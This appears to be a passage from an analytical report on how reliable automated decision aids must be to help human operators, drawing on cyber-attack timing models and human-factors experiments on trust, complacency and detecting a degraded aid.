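US joint military doctrine defines wartime reserve modes as characteristics and operating procedures of equipment that will help in war if opposing commanders do not know about or misunderstand them beforehand. Opponents who learned of these modes in advance could exploit or neutralise them. The definition covers sensors, communications, navigation aids, threat recognition, weapons and countermeasures. For example, a radar might have a pulse pattern that its crews never transmit in peacetime.

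The doctrine lists these modes among the ways of protecting one's own equipment, so an enemy may keep them for reasons unrelated to the other side's aids. They still defeat an aid tuned on signals that its own side recorded in peacetime, because the aid has no example of the new pattern. If the aid has an "unknown" label, it may use that, which at least warns the crew. If it can only choose among known types, it will display the nearest match with no sign that the signal is new. The same doctrine warns that systems are more likely to have reliability problems in an electromagnetic environment different from the one they were designed and tested for.

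More peacetime recordings of the same kind make the reliability figure more precise but do not make it apply to war, because the enemy deliberately withholds the missing signals. A force can guess at the enemy's possible modes and train the aid on invented signals, but secrecy limits how much it can use even its own reserve modes in exercises.

Reserve modes can also mislead the operator, who learned from the same peacetime signals. Suppose the aid is right on 95% of familiar signals and always wrong on new ones, while the operator alone is right on 80% of familiar signals and 40% of new ones. The aid is more accurate until new signals make up about 27% of all cases, when both are right 69% of the time. If the operator were still right on 80% of new signals, this threshold would be 16%, as in the selective attack. Break-even reliability measured in peacetime may therefore be too high for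 war, and a crew that drops the aid as soon as its accuracy falls below 80% could be switching to their own judgment when it is even less accurate.

### Reasons to attack early

Many attackers do not wait to use a new method of attack. Axelrod and Iliev note that criminals who exploit stolen credit cards face much the same stakes every day, and that terrorists intent on causing harm may too. Such attackers do best by using a method as soon and for as long as possible.

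An enemy state may also fear losing a method before war comes, because somebody may leak it, the defender may find the flaw, or a routine update may remove the flaw by accident. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that other people independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of the flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers within three years, which suggests a persistence close to 1 for an attack using them. But they also argue that a growing market in zero-day exploits puts more people to work looking for flaws, so each method expires sooner and its owner should be willing to use it when less is at stake. If that reasoning carries over to aids, retraining an aid every few months would push the enemy to use a method quickly, and the aid's reliability in peacetime would then be a better guide to its reliability in war.

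Peace can give a state a reason to use its method. Axelrod observes in a note, crediting William R. Harris, that if the risk of losing a method is constant per year, the risk per event is greater in peacetime, when important events are far apart. A state that expects a long peace may therefore use its method to influence the other side's defence investments and force posture. For example, it might want the other side to discard a good aid.

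Both models leave out the chance that an attack method never worked. The enemy cannot fully test a method without the real aid and crew, and testing it against them may reveal it. Suppose a method has an even chance of working, a successful raid gains 100, and a test leaves a 30% chance that the method remains usable. An enemy who tests first, and raids only if the method works and remains usable, can expect 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 15. Raiding without a test has a higher expected value unless a failed raid would lose the enemy more than 70. An enemy facing heavy losses from failure therefore has reason to test methods in peacetime, so unusual clusters of peacetime errors deserve investigation even when the aid's average reliability stays high.

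Some attacks also need time to take effect. *Malware Epidemics Effects in a Lanchester Conflict Model* (2018) combines the spread of malicious software with Lanchester's equations, which describe how two fighting forces wear each other down. The best time to release the malware is when infections will peak during combat. Releasing it too early gives the defender time to patch its equipment before combat, while releasing it too late leaves too few units infected to influence the fighting. This kind of attacker must therefore act shortly before the stakes become high, and can misjudge when that will happen.

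Fear of imitation, by contrast, gives an attacker reason to wait. Britain delayed using radar-reflecting strips until 1943 partly because Germany could copy them. In the 2014 equation, this risk would be a loss subtracted from the gain, which raises the threshold for using the weapon.

### How the models compare with events

Axelrod and Iliev apply their model to four cases. One is Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. They judge that its persistence was low because it relied on four zero-day exploits. Its makers took great care over stealth, and it avoided detection for 17 months. It made centrifuges speed up in short, damaging bursts and hid the change from operators at the control panel, which is a clear instance of silent degradation. The stakes were also high, so the model predicts use as soon as possible, and Axelrod and Iliev think that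 is what happened. They attribute Iran's hasty 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which the company noticed promptly, to the high stakes of showing a response to Stuxnet.

Axelrod and Iliev explain routine Chinese cyber espionage by either the low persistence of the methods or their high stealth against careless targets. Their fourth case is economic. In 2010 China, which controlled 97% of the world's rare-earth exports, halted them during a dispute with Japan over a detained trawler captain. Japan released him within three days, but importing countries then invested in other sources, and China lost the ability to do it again. The embargo had high persistence and low stealth, much like a secret way of defeating an aid, and Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have saved it for higher stakes.

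These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it. Axelrod and Iliev estimated the probabilities after the events, without the attackers' estimates, and could treat the one case that did not fit as a mistake by the attacker. A real test would need stealth and persistence estimated beforehand for a set of methods, including some that were never used, and states keep unused methods secret.

The model's main practical weakness is that its inputs are hard to estimate, which Axelrod and Iliev list as an open problem. How much a poor estimate matters depends on the stakes. In the worked case, choosing a threshold of 2 when 3 is best gives the attacker almost the same value (5.75 against 5.77). In the war example, using the method at every opportunity loses more than two-thirds of its value. A defender trying to infer the enemy's threshold has even less information. However, *New cyber-attack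 model helps hackers time the next Stuxnet* (The Conversation, 2014) suggested that the model's simplicity might be a strength while strategy for cyber weapons was still immature.

The assumption that each year's stakes are independent of the last year's is also doubtful in a war, when high stakes today make high stakes tomorrow likely. Axelrod and Iliev leave out this dependence but concede that it could matter over very short intervals. Axelrod's earlier paper reports that a threshold rule need not be best in a broader class of models. An enemy might reasonably save an attack method on the first day of a war for the third, when the defender has committed its reserves, so a few good days of fighting do not show that the aid is safe.

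The 2014 model also leaves out a defender who plans ahead. Axelrod and Iliev call for a version in which each side can attack the other and both learn. *When to Deceive* (Yang and Zhu, 2025) covers part of this by modelling when a network's defender should use deceptions, which cost money and may become less effective over time, while the attacker adapts and the defender updates its beliefs about the attacker. A defending force could similarly reserve one mode of its aid for war, but its crews would then begin the war with an aid whose behaviour they had never seen.

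## Experiments with steady reliability: when an aid is worse than none

A crew that suspects an attack has to judge how unreliable the aid must be before they are better off without it. In most experiments on imperfect aids, the question is easier because the aid's reliability stays fixed while people work with it. Researchers often estimate that people in such experiments do better without the aid once its reliability falls below about 70%.

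### Where the 70% figure comes from

*The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, a 2007 review by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, estimated how reliable a diagnostic aid must be to help its user. Schuler (2024) describes the method in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a University of Michigan dissertation. Wickens and Dixon took 35 data points from 20 studies of aids that diagnose whether something is present, and fitted a line relating an aid's benefit, compared with performance without an aid, to its reliability. The benefit shrank as reliability fell and reached zero at about 0.70. Below that, people diagnosed less accurately with the aid than without it.

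The data points scatter widely around this line. Reliability explained 41% of the variance, and the rest came from other sources, such as the task, the participants or chance. With one predictor, 41% implies a typical scatter, measured along the reliability axis, of about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the aids' reliabilities. If that standard deviation was 12 percentage points (an assumption for illustration), a typical data point shows the benefit that the line predicts for an aid about 14 points more or less reliable. Small groups add noise to this scatter, so true break-even points vary less, but one task could plausibly break even at 60% reliability and another at 80%. The 35 data points are also not independent, because some studies supplied more than one.

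Workload complicates the comparison, because many participants in such experiments also do a second task. Wickens and Dixon found that people compensated for a poor aid in a way that protected their performance on the second task. Measuring only the aided task can therefore make an aid look better or worse than it is. In Schuler's experiments, participants accepted some loss of accuracy in spotting threats so that they could give more attention to steering a cursor. An aid that allows such a trade may be worth having even if accuracy is lower with it.

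A poor aid can still be better than none when people make up for its errors with extra effort. In *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, four groups used alarms that sometimes missed faults and were 68.75%, 75%, 87.5% or 93.75% reliable. All four did better than a group without alarms, and the group with the most reliable alarm did best. However, the group with the least reliable alarm had to work harder to divide its attention, and it did worse on the other task. A radar operator with spare time could make the same effort, but one with forty tracks on the screen may not be able to.

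High workload also lowers the accuracy an aid needs to be useful. An operator who is right on 80% of tracks in calm conditions might manage only 65% in a busy raid, and an aid that is right on 70% would then be worth keeping. But the busier the crew, the less time it has to catch the aid's errors.

### Direct comparisons with no aid

In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2021) had people judge whether a signal was present, either alone or with an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The 85% and 96% aids improved people's ability to tell signal from noise, but the 60% aid did not. An aid therefore begins to help on this task somewhere between 60% and 85% reliability, which is consistent with a 70% threshold but only weak evidence for it.

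Bartlett and McCarley also compared people's results with the best anyone could achieve by combining their own judgement with the aid's. People gave the aid too little weight. This was close to the right policy with the 60% aid, which deserves little weight, but with the better aids people missed much of the possible gain.

In earlier experiments, reported in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (2017), Bartlett and McCarley examined how people combine their own judgement with an aid's. Participants judged whether blue or orange dots were slightly more common in an image, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with seven models of how a person and an aid might reach a joint answer. In the best model, the person weights the strength of their own evidence and the aid's by how well each tells the two colours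 apart. In one of the worst, the person settles every disagreement by tossing a coin. Participants' performance came closest to the two least efficient models.

The radar operator, who is right on 80% of tracks alone and has an aid that is right on 95%, would be right on 87.5% with the coin toss, 95% by accepting every label, and about 97% with the best combination. The best combination requires the aid to show how strong its evidence is, and the operator and the aid to make their errors independently. People can therefore fall well short of the best result and still do much better with a good aid than alone.

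The break-even point can also be lower than 70%. In *Effects of System Reliability on Workload and Performance in Image Recognition Tasks*, Xu, Ma and colleagues had people recognise types of vehicle with the help of automation that was 90%, 70% or 50% reliable. At 90%, it shortened the task significantly and reduced reported workload. It still helped at 70% but hindered people at 50%, though not significantly. The researchers estimate that the automation would have had no effect at about 55% reliability. This figure is not strictly comparable with a break-even point for accuracy, because the benefits they describe include speed.

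In their gauge experiment, Dixon and colleagues found that an aid that was 60% accurate harmed detection when it gave false alarms, but did not reliably harm it when it missed faults. They measured detection by d′, which is 0 for guessing and close to 5 for near-perfect performance. Students without an aid scored 3.03, those whose aid missed faults scored 2.61, and those whose aid gave false alarms scored 2.04. For a person equally prone to misses and false alarms, these scores correspond to about 93.5%, 90% and 85% correct. Students without an aid also tracked the target better than the two groups with imperfect aids taken together.

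| Experiment | Aid's reliability | Errors the aid made | Compared with no aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues | 60% | False alarms only | Worse at detecting faults |
| Dixon and colleagues | 60% | Misses only | No significant difference in detecting faults |
| Bartlett and McCarley (2021) | 60% | Not separated here | No improvement |
| Bartlett and McCarley (2021) | 85% and 96% | Not separated here | Better |
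| *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation* | 68.75% to 93.75% | Mostly misses | Better at all four levels, with a cost to the other task at the lowest |
| Xu and colleagues | 50% | Not separated here | Slightly worse, not significantly |
| Xu and colleagues | 70% and 90% | Not separated here | Better |

These results consistently show that aids more than about 85% reliable help and that aids near 50% do not. The results conflict for the range in between, where a crew would most need an answer.

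### When people stop following an aid

Break-even reliability describes how well people do with an aid, while Schuler's dissertation includes a meta-analysis of how often they follow it. He searched for work published between January 1996 and June 2021 and found 22 studies in which people did at least two tasks at once with an imperfect aid that gave yes-or-no diagnoses. He recorded how often they followed the aid without checking and, where the studies allowed, how often they checked its answer against other information.

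Schuler measured reliability separately for alerts and for silence. For each 10-point rise in the share of alerts that were true, people followed alerts without checking about 7 points more often and checked them about 5 points less often. For each 10-point rise in the reliability of silence, they followed it without checking about 9 points more often and checked about 9 points less often. People mostly checked when reliability was below about 70% for alerts or about 60% for silence, and mostly followed when it was higher.

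Schuler notes how close this is to Wickens and Dixon's crossover and concludes that people check at about the right times. The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the share of alerts that are true can differ greatly from overall reliability when real targets are rare. The data on checking also come from only three articles for alerts and two for silence. Finally, a crossing point in behaviour cannot show whether the people who checked did better than they would have without the aid.

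Schuler's crossing points are restricted to yes-or-no diagnoses, so they may not apply to the many newer machine-learning aids that can attach a graded confidence or an explanation to a label.

Trained aircrew may respond less to reliability than Schuler's averages suggest. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025; numbered in the laboratory's 2026 series) reports a US Army study of 17 Army aviators who averaged about 2,190 flight hours. Each aviator completed four five-minute trials of a computer simulation, tracking a target, monitoring systems, managing resources and handling communications at the same time. Automation was available for every task and was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

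The aviators used the automation about equally at 70% and 90% reliability. Ranes and colleagues suggest that they may have regarded both levels as good enough. Each additional 10% of automation use was associated with a rise of about one point in the task score, but the aviators' ratings of their own workload did not fall. Neither their general inclination to trust technology nor their trust in this automation predicted how much they used it. They were more likely to accept a prompt to switch it on when their workload was high.

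That reading is possible, but the study can't confirm it or rule it out. Schuler's figures for overall reliability imply that a fall of 20 points would reduce unchecked following by about 11 points, and an experiment with 17 people could easily miss an effect of that size. The researchers also lowered reliability by changing how quickly and precisely the automation did the tasks, which is different from an aid putting false labels on a screen. Every trial used automation, so the study gives no break-even point. It is mainly useful here as a warning that experienced operators may use an aid at the supposed break-even level as readily as a much better one.

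### Why 70% is not a constant

Part of the explanation for the different break-even points is arithmetic. Suppose an operator adopts the aid's label on a share D of cases and judges the others alone, without any inkling of which labels are wrong. If r is the aid's reliability and u is the operator's unaided accuracy, then

accuracy of the pair = D × r + (1 − D) × u

The pair is more accurate than the operator alone whenever r is greater than u, whatever the value of D. Break-even reliability is therefore the operator's unaided accuracy, so an operator who is right 70% of the time alone breaks even with an aid that is 70% reliable. The coin-toss model that Bartlett and McCarley tested is the case where D is one half. The unaided students in the gauge experiment were right on about 93% of trials, so a 60% aid could do little to help them. Even a perfect aid raised their score only from 3.03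 to 3.20, which was not a significant gain.

Operators who can see the raw data behind a label do better than the formula predicts, because they reject wrong labels more often than right ones. In the gauge experiment, students whose aid gave false alarms followed 93% of its correct alerts but only 35% of its false ones.

In the radar example, an operator who adopts 80% of labels unchecked and judges the rest alone agrees with 96% of the correct labels and 84% of the wrong ones. A second operator, who looks at the radar picture more often, might agree with 95% of the correct labels but only 60% of the wrong ones. In peacetime, when the aid is 95% reliable, both are right on about 92% of tracks. But the aid helps the first operator only when its reliability is above 80%, and the second only when it is above about 73%. If reliability falls to 50%, the first is right on 56% of tracks and the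 second on 67.5%. A commander could not tell from an exercise score of 92% which kind of operator he or she has.

Access to raw data can also change which mistakes people make. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues, published in 2014, in which people ran a simulated chemical plant. Participants ignored a large share of the alarms when many were false and they had no way to check them. They ignored far fewer when they could check, even when checking took more effort. A heavier second task made them ignore alarms again.

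Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how serious errors are. Schuler gives a rule, which he credits to his supervisor Jessie Yang, for an operator who can check whether an alert is true. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 1 and a check loses 0.5, the operator should check when between 25% and 75% of alerts are true, act on the alert without checking above that range, and ignore it below. If acting on a false alert loses 5 points instead, because it may mean firing on a friendly aircraft, the upper limit rises from 75% to about 92%.

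**The mix of false alarms and misses.** The gauge experiment suggests that false alarms do more harm than misses, but other work suggests the opposite. Schuler reports an experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010) in which people cut their unchecked responses to alerts by roughly 25% when the share of true alerts fell from 90% to 70%. They cut their reliance on silence by a similar amount when the share of correct silences fell only from 98% to 93%. Participants seem to have minded a missed event much more than a false alarm.

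A cockpit alert produced a similar result. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots steered a cursor while watching for aircraft on a collision course. An alert that was right 75% of the time helped them. Among 80 aircraft, it made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in one experiment, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in the other. With more false alarms and fewer misses, the pilots were more accurate and steered better, although they were less ready to comply with the alerts.

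Several differences could account for the contrast with the gauge experiment. The pilots saw four false alarms for every miss, while the students saw 32 false alarms and no misses. The pilots could also check a conflict on a display with a ring that marked the safe distance, which was probably easier to read than the gauge. The pilots' results come from two separate experiments with small groups, so the difference between the settings may partly reflect who took part. It is unsafe to assume that either kind of error is always worse.

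An aid that is always right on one kind of label, like the two 95% aids compared earlier, has no single break-even figure. Schuler describes a 2009 experiment by Wang and colleagues on a device that helps soldiers tell friend from enemy. The device was always right when it identified a target as a friend, but a target it labelled "unknown" could be a friend, an enemy or a neutral. Participants who knew how far to trust the device's answers relied on it more appropriately than those who did not.

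The share of an aid's alerts that are true depends on how common real targets are. Suppose an aid flags 95% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 5% of the others, so that it is 95% reliable whatever the mix. If half of all tracks are hostile, 95% of its alerts are true. That share falls to 68% if one track in ten is hostile, and to 16% if one in a hundred is. According to Wickens and Colcombe, more than half of all alarms may be false in some air traffic control systems for this reason.

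Laboratory experiments usually make targets common so that participants see enough of them. Half the trials in the gauge experiment contained a fault, and more than half of the aircraft in the pilots' first experiment were on a conflicting course. A break-even reliability from such an experiment does not apply to a quiet sector where hostile tracks are rare. There, a crew that follows Schuler's averages would check most alerts from a 95% reliable aid and nearly always accept the absence of an alert.

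An attack that makes an aid miss targets is also harder to notice when targets are rare. In the selective attack described earlier, the aid labelled every hostile track harmless, yet 89.5% of its harmless labels were right. That is far above the level at which people in Schuler's studies began to check for themselves when the aid gave no alarm.

### How many cases can an enemy attack before the aid stops paying?

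The same arithmetic applies to the radar crew under attack. If the operator adopts the aid's label on 80% of tracks and judges the others alone, and the aid is right 95% of the time, the operator and aid together are right on 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92% of tracks. On attacked tracks, where the aid is right only half the time, they are right on 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% = 56%. The operator alone would be right on 80% of tracks, attacked or not.

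If the enemy attacks a share s of the tracks, the pair's accuracy is 92% × (1 − s) + 56% × s. This equals 80% when s is one third, so the aid improves accuracy on average as long as the enemy attacks less than a third of the tracks.

The limit does not depend on how often the operator adopts the label, because adopting more labels increases the gain on normal tracks and the loss on attacked ones in the same proportion. An operator who adopts half of them also breaks even at one third, but gains less in peace and loses less under attack.

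The limit depends heavily on how much harm an error does. Suppose an error on an attacked track does five times as much harm as one on a normal track, perhaps because the enemy attacks the aid only where a strike aircraft is coming through. Each normal track then brings a gain of 12 points and each attacked track a weighted loss of 5 × 24 = 120 points. The two balance when 12 × (1 − s) = 120 × s, which gives a limit of about 9%.

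If 20 of 200 tracks are hostile, an enemy who attacks only those already exceeds the limit. On the 180 normal tracks, the pair makes 21.6 fewer errors than the operator would alone. On the 20 hostile tracks it makes 4.8 more, which count as 24. The aid now does slightly more harm than good, even though the pair is right on 88.4% of all tracks and the operator alone would be right on 80%.

If the aid is wrong on every attacked track, the limit is the 16% calculated earlier for a selective attack. It falls below 4% if errors on those tracks are five times as harmful.

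These figures assume that the errors are independent, meaning that the operator adopts wrong labels as readily as right ones and is as accurate unaided on attacked tracks as on others. Both assumptions could fail. The more watchful operator, who rejects 40% of wrong labels, can tolerate an attack on about half of all tracks, or about 16% if errors on attacked tracks count five times as much. An attack may also mislead the operator, as unfamiliar reserve modes can. If unaided accuracy on attacked tracks falls to 60%, switching the aid off gains little, and the aid remains worth using until the enemy attacks 60% of all tracks.

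The other assumption is that the operator does not adapt, but people who have worked with a poor aid for some time follow it less. Across the studies in Schuler's meta-analysis, unchecked following fell by about 5.7 points for each 10-point fall in overall reliability. If the radar operator followed that pattern, a fall from 95% to 50% would cut the share of adopted labels from 80% to about 54%. The pair would then be right on about 64% of tracks, compared with 56% without adaptation and 80% for the operator alone. This calculation applies a difference between studies to one person, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that even complete ordinary adaptation would not make a badly degraded aid harmless.

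### What a fixed aid cannot show

In these experiments, the aid's reliability stayed the same for a whole session, or at least a whole trial. Researchers often warned participants about errors, as they did with the pilots and with the students who used the gauge. Participants could settle into habits that suited the aid they had.

The 70% threshold is probably too low for a crew under attack, because the crew formed its habits with a much better aid. Someone used to a 70% aid checks it often and catches many of its errors, as the more watchful radar operator does, so the aid can be less reliable and still help. An operator used to a 95% aid checks little, so the aid stops helping at a reliability closer to the operator's unaided accuracy. At the start of an attack, a 75% reliable aid might therefore do harm that an experiment with a steady 75% aid would not reveal.

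The researchers also did not try to make the aid's errors as damaging as possible. In the pilots' first experiment, the alert's 20 errors fell at random among the 80 aircraft, half of them misses and half false alarms, and the alert caught 78% of the conflicts. An enemy who could cause 20 errors could make them all misses, which would leave the alert 75% reliable but cut the share of conflicts caught to 57%. The enemy could also time the misses for the moments when the pilot was busiest, since the pilots took longer to respond to conflicts when the steering task was harder.

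## Experiments in which an aid's reliability falls

Researchers study people who have come to rely on a good aid by letting it work well for a while and then making it less reliable without telling them. Some look only at the first error after the reliable period. Others keep the aid unreliable for dozens of cases to see whether people adapt.

### The first failure after a good record

The classic experiment is by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Participants did three flight-simulator tasks at once, tracking a target, managing fuel and watching gauges for faults. An automatic system dealt with most of the gauge faults, and participants had to catch the ones it missed. The system's reliability stayed at about 88% or about 56% for some participants and alternated between those two levels for the others. Participants caught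 about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant and about four-fifths when it varied.

In a second experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges, and they caught the failures well even when the system's reliability was constant. People could therefore still see faults after a constant record, but they missed them when other tasks competed for their attention and nothing in the system's behaviour drew them back to the gauges.

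Complacency in this sense is mostly a matter of where operators direct their attention. In the exercises, a radar operator who checks one label in ten finds a wrong one about once in 200 tracks, so nearly every check takes time from other work and finds no error. When the attack cuts the aid's reliability to 50%, the same operator finds a wrong label about once in 20 tracks, and by then has accepted about nine others. An operator who checks every second label finds the first wrong one after about four tracks.

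How the aid fails also matters. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, had people diagnose faults in a simulated process plant. A decision aid gave correct advice for several trials and then, without warning, stopped giving advice to one group and gave wrong advice to the other. Losing the advice slowed people down and made them somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

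Jamming that blanks an aid resembles the missing advice, and spoofing resembles the wrong advice, so the result suggests that a first successful spoof will usually do more damage than a first successful jam. There is less evidence than for aids with steady reliability, because each participant can provide only one measurement of a first failure.

### A sudden drop that lasts

Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022), in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, kept an aid unreliable for much longer. Their two experiments are among the ship-classification experiments used earlier to compare learning models. For each ship, students chose one of six types, stated their confidence, saw the aid's recommendation, accepted or rejected it, and then learned the right answer.

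In the experiment closest to a wartime attack, the researchers told students that the aid had been 90% reliable. Its reliability was 90% for the first 40 ships, fell to 70%, 50% or 30% for the next 40, depending on the group, and returned to 90% for the last 80.

The students' estimates did not match the aid's reliability even at the start. According to *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, which reanalysed these data, the estimates moved towards the true figure but lagged behind it and did not fully catch up. That reanalysis also gives each group's average starting estimate and slow learning rate, from which one can reconstruct roughly how far behind the students were:

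| True reliability in the bad spell | Estimate just before the fall | Estimate after 40 bad-spell ships | Estimate 40 ships after the aid recovered | Estimate 80 ships after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 89% | 41% | 81% | 88% |
| 50% | 86% | 66% | 79% | 85% |
| 70% | 81% | 78% | 82% | 84% |

(These figures leave out the students' short-lived reactions to the latest answer. They also use averages that the source rounds to two decimal places, which matters most for the slow learners in the bottom row.)

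On this reconstruction, a 60-point fall in reliability moved the estimate by nearly 50 points, but a 20-point fall moved it by only about 3 points. After 40 cases with an aid that is 70% reliable, a radar operator who is right on 80% of tracks without help would still think the aid was about as good as their own judgement.

Hutchinson and colleagues report that students who had been through a spell of low reliability gave lower estimates once the aid was reliable again. They found the same in another experiment, where the aid's reliability switched between 95% and 55% every 40 ships.

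Students accepted more of the aid's advice when they thought the aid was more reliable than their own classification, as assumed in the radar calculations. But after a period of low reliability, their acceptance rates matched their estimates of the aid's reliability less closely. Asking a crew how good it thinks its aid is would therefore be a poorer guide to its behaviour after an attack, when a commander would most want to know, than before one.

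These conditions were easier than combat in two ways. The students had to give their own answer before they saw the aid's, so they always had an independent judgement to compare with it, and they learned the correct answer within seconds.

### A decline in small steps

Some aids get worse gradually, perhaps because an enemy wants to avoid a conspicuous change. Rittenberg and colleagues tested a gradual decline in an experiment published in *Human Factors*, which Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) built on in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*. The 98 participants judged 300 images of blue and orange squares, mixed 51 to 49, after seeing an aid's recommendation. For one group, the aid's reliability fell from 100% to 50%, by 10 points every 50 images. For the other, it rose from 50% to 100%. The researchers warned participants that the aid's accuracy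 could vary from place to place, but never told them whether an answer was right.

In the group whose aid became less reliable, trust rose slightly at first and then fell, later than the aid's reliability did. Participants' accuracy fell along with the aid's. Trust also fell in the group whose aid improved, even though that aid ended up perfect. The experiment had no group whose aid stayed equally reliable, so some of the decline in both groups may be due to 300 repetitions of a dull task.

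In a follow-up experiment, the aid's reliability started at 70% and rose to 100%, where it stayed for the last three blocks (150 images). This time trust rose with reliability and then levelled off. Participants still got only 80–85% of those last images right, although they would have made no errors by accepting every recommendation.

Trust ratings do not measure what people do with advice, so Holland and colleagues had 80 people answer first, see the aid's recommendation and then answer again. They recorded how often people switched to the aid's answer when it differed from their own. Trust ratings stayed flat both in the group whose aid got worse and in the group whose aid got better, but switching became less common in the first group and more common in the second, by 2 to 3 percentage points per block.

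Holland and colleagues conclude that people's use of the aid followed its reliability although their trust did not. The evidence is modest, because the difference between the two groups' trends was statistically significant but neither trend was significant by itself. The result could also arise without any learning. When a perfect aid disagrees with someone, that person is always wrong, and probably unsure. When a 50% aid disagrees with someone who is right 70% of the time alone, the person is right in 70% of those disagreements, and probably surer. People who kept the answers they felt sure of would therefore switch less often as the aid declined, even if their opinion of it did not change.

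### How large a fall people notice

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, measured how far an aid's reliability must fall before people report it. They reanalysed one of their earlier experiments, in which 60 people inspected images of smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that was 75% or 90% reliable. After at least 60 practice cases, participants worked through 100 more, checking each of the aid's outputs. They were to press a "Failure" button as soon as they thought the aid's reliability had permanently dropped. Its reliability had fallen by 0, 5 or 10 percentage points.

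Tan and colleagues fitted curves relating the size of the fall in reliability to the chance that a person had pressed the button. The last column below gives their threshold for the 90% aid, which is the fall at which that chance was 50%. The other columns are calculated from their curves and describe a typical participant.

| Cases watched | Reported a failure, no fall | Reported, fall of 5 points | Reported, fall of 10 points | Fall at which half report |
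|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 3% | 14% | 15.7 points |
| 40 | 2% | 13% | 53% | 9.7 points |
| 60 | 4% | 28% | 79% | 7.1 points |
| 80 | 6% | 43% | 89% | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 9% | 55% | 94% | 4.6 points |

The figure for 20 cases is an extrapolation, since no participant experienced a fall larger than 10 points. Participants also varied widely in their inclination to report. After 40 cases with a 10-point fall, the chance of having pressed the button was about 15% for someone one standard deviation below the average inclination and about 88% for someone one standard deviation above it.

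For the 75% aid, the threshold after 100 cases was only 2.5 points. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good early record makes people more inclined to dismiss errors as chance, which is probably part of the explanation. But the lower threshold came with many more false reports. By the hundredth case, a typical participant had about a 31% chance of having reported a failure in a 75% aid that had not changed, against 9% for the 90% aid. When reliability fell by 10 points, the chance of having reported a failure was 91% for the 75% aid and 94% for the 90% aid. People with the better aid were therefore better detectors overall. Each error by a good aid carries more information, because a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20% is easier to see than a rise from 25% to 35%.

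A good record thus leads people to watch an aid less closely, as the gauge-watchers did, but it also makes each error they notice stronger evidence that the aid's reliability has fallen.

The participants did about as well as anyone could. Suppose the aid's errors occurred at random, and someone who counted them perfectly reported a failure after seeing nine within 40 cases. That person would detect a fall in reliability from 90% to 80% about 41% of the time and report a failure falsely about 2% of the time. A typical participant did at least as well, which suggests that conditions were nearly ideal. Watching for a decline was part of the participants' job, they had just seen the aid's normal performance, and they examined every case. A radar crew does not routinely work under any of these conditions.

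Operators might still notice the selective attack described earlier. It lowers the aid's overall reliability by 9.5 points, close to the threshold for 40 cases, so half of a group of equally attentive operators might suspect something after about 40 tracks whose true identity they knew. They would still not know that the aid was failing only on hostile tracks.

### Advice that turns bad in a chess task

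Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, examined a much larger fall, using data that Chong and colleagues had collected from 100 people. For each of 30 chess problems, participants chose a move, saw an aid's suggestion and then chose a final move. For one group, the aid gave good advice 80% of the time up to the twentieth problem and 20% of the time afterwards. For the comparison group, the order was reversed. Liu's analysis had no group whose aid's reliability stayed the same.

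The share of good final moves was 70% in problems 11 to 20. It fell to 21% in the next five problems, when the aid began giving bad advice, and then rose to 33% in the last five. Only about 8% of the participants whom Liu could score individually recovered to nine-tenths of their earlier level. The moves people chose before seeing advice did not change comparably in quality, so the drop came from the advice and not from harder problems or tiredness.

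The partial recovery is less certain, because each of the two later windows contains only five problems. One or two positions where the aid happened to be right could account for much of the difference between them.

The fall from 70% to 21% also does not show how much worse the bad aid was than no aid, because part of the fall came from losing good advice. People's unaided accuracy can be estimated by assuming that they adopted the same share of the aid's moves before and after the change. Using the average of the last ten problems (27%), the estimate is about 44%, so the bad aid lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points. Using only the first five problems with the bad aid, the estimate is about 24%, so the bad aid barely lowered accuracy. An experiment on attacked aids needs a group that works alone throughout to distinguish these cases.

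### What outcome feedback changes

The students who classified ships learned the correct answer after every case. Without such feedback, people may fail to adjust at all, as the experiments with conversational advisers mentioned earlier suggest. In the first two experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, students answered 30 reasoning questions, discussed five of them with a language-model adviser, and could then change their answers. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the student. In the fifth, it disagreed with every student.

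| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Persuaded in the fifth, with feedback | Persuaded in the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

With feedback, an adviser's bad record reduced its influence, but an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four still persuaded most students. (The fifth question was one on which they had been unsure, which made persuasion easier.)

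The third experiment randomly assigned students to receive feedback or no feedback. The fifth question was one that the student had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. For students whose adviser had been right four times, this was the adviser's first failure, and 67% of those with feedback gave up their correct answer, compared with 38% of those without. Among students whose adviser had always been wrong, 21% with feedback and 48% without it gave up their correct answer.

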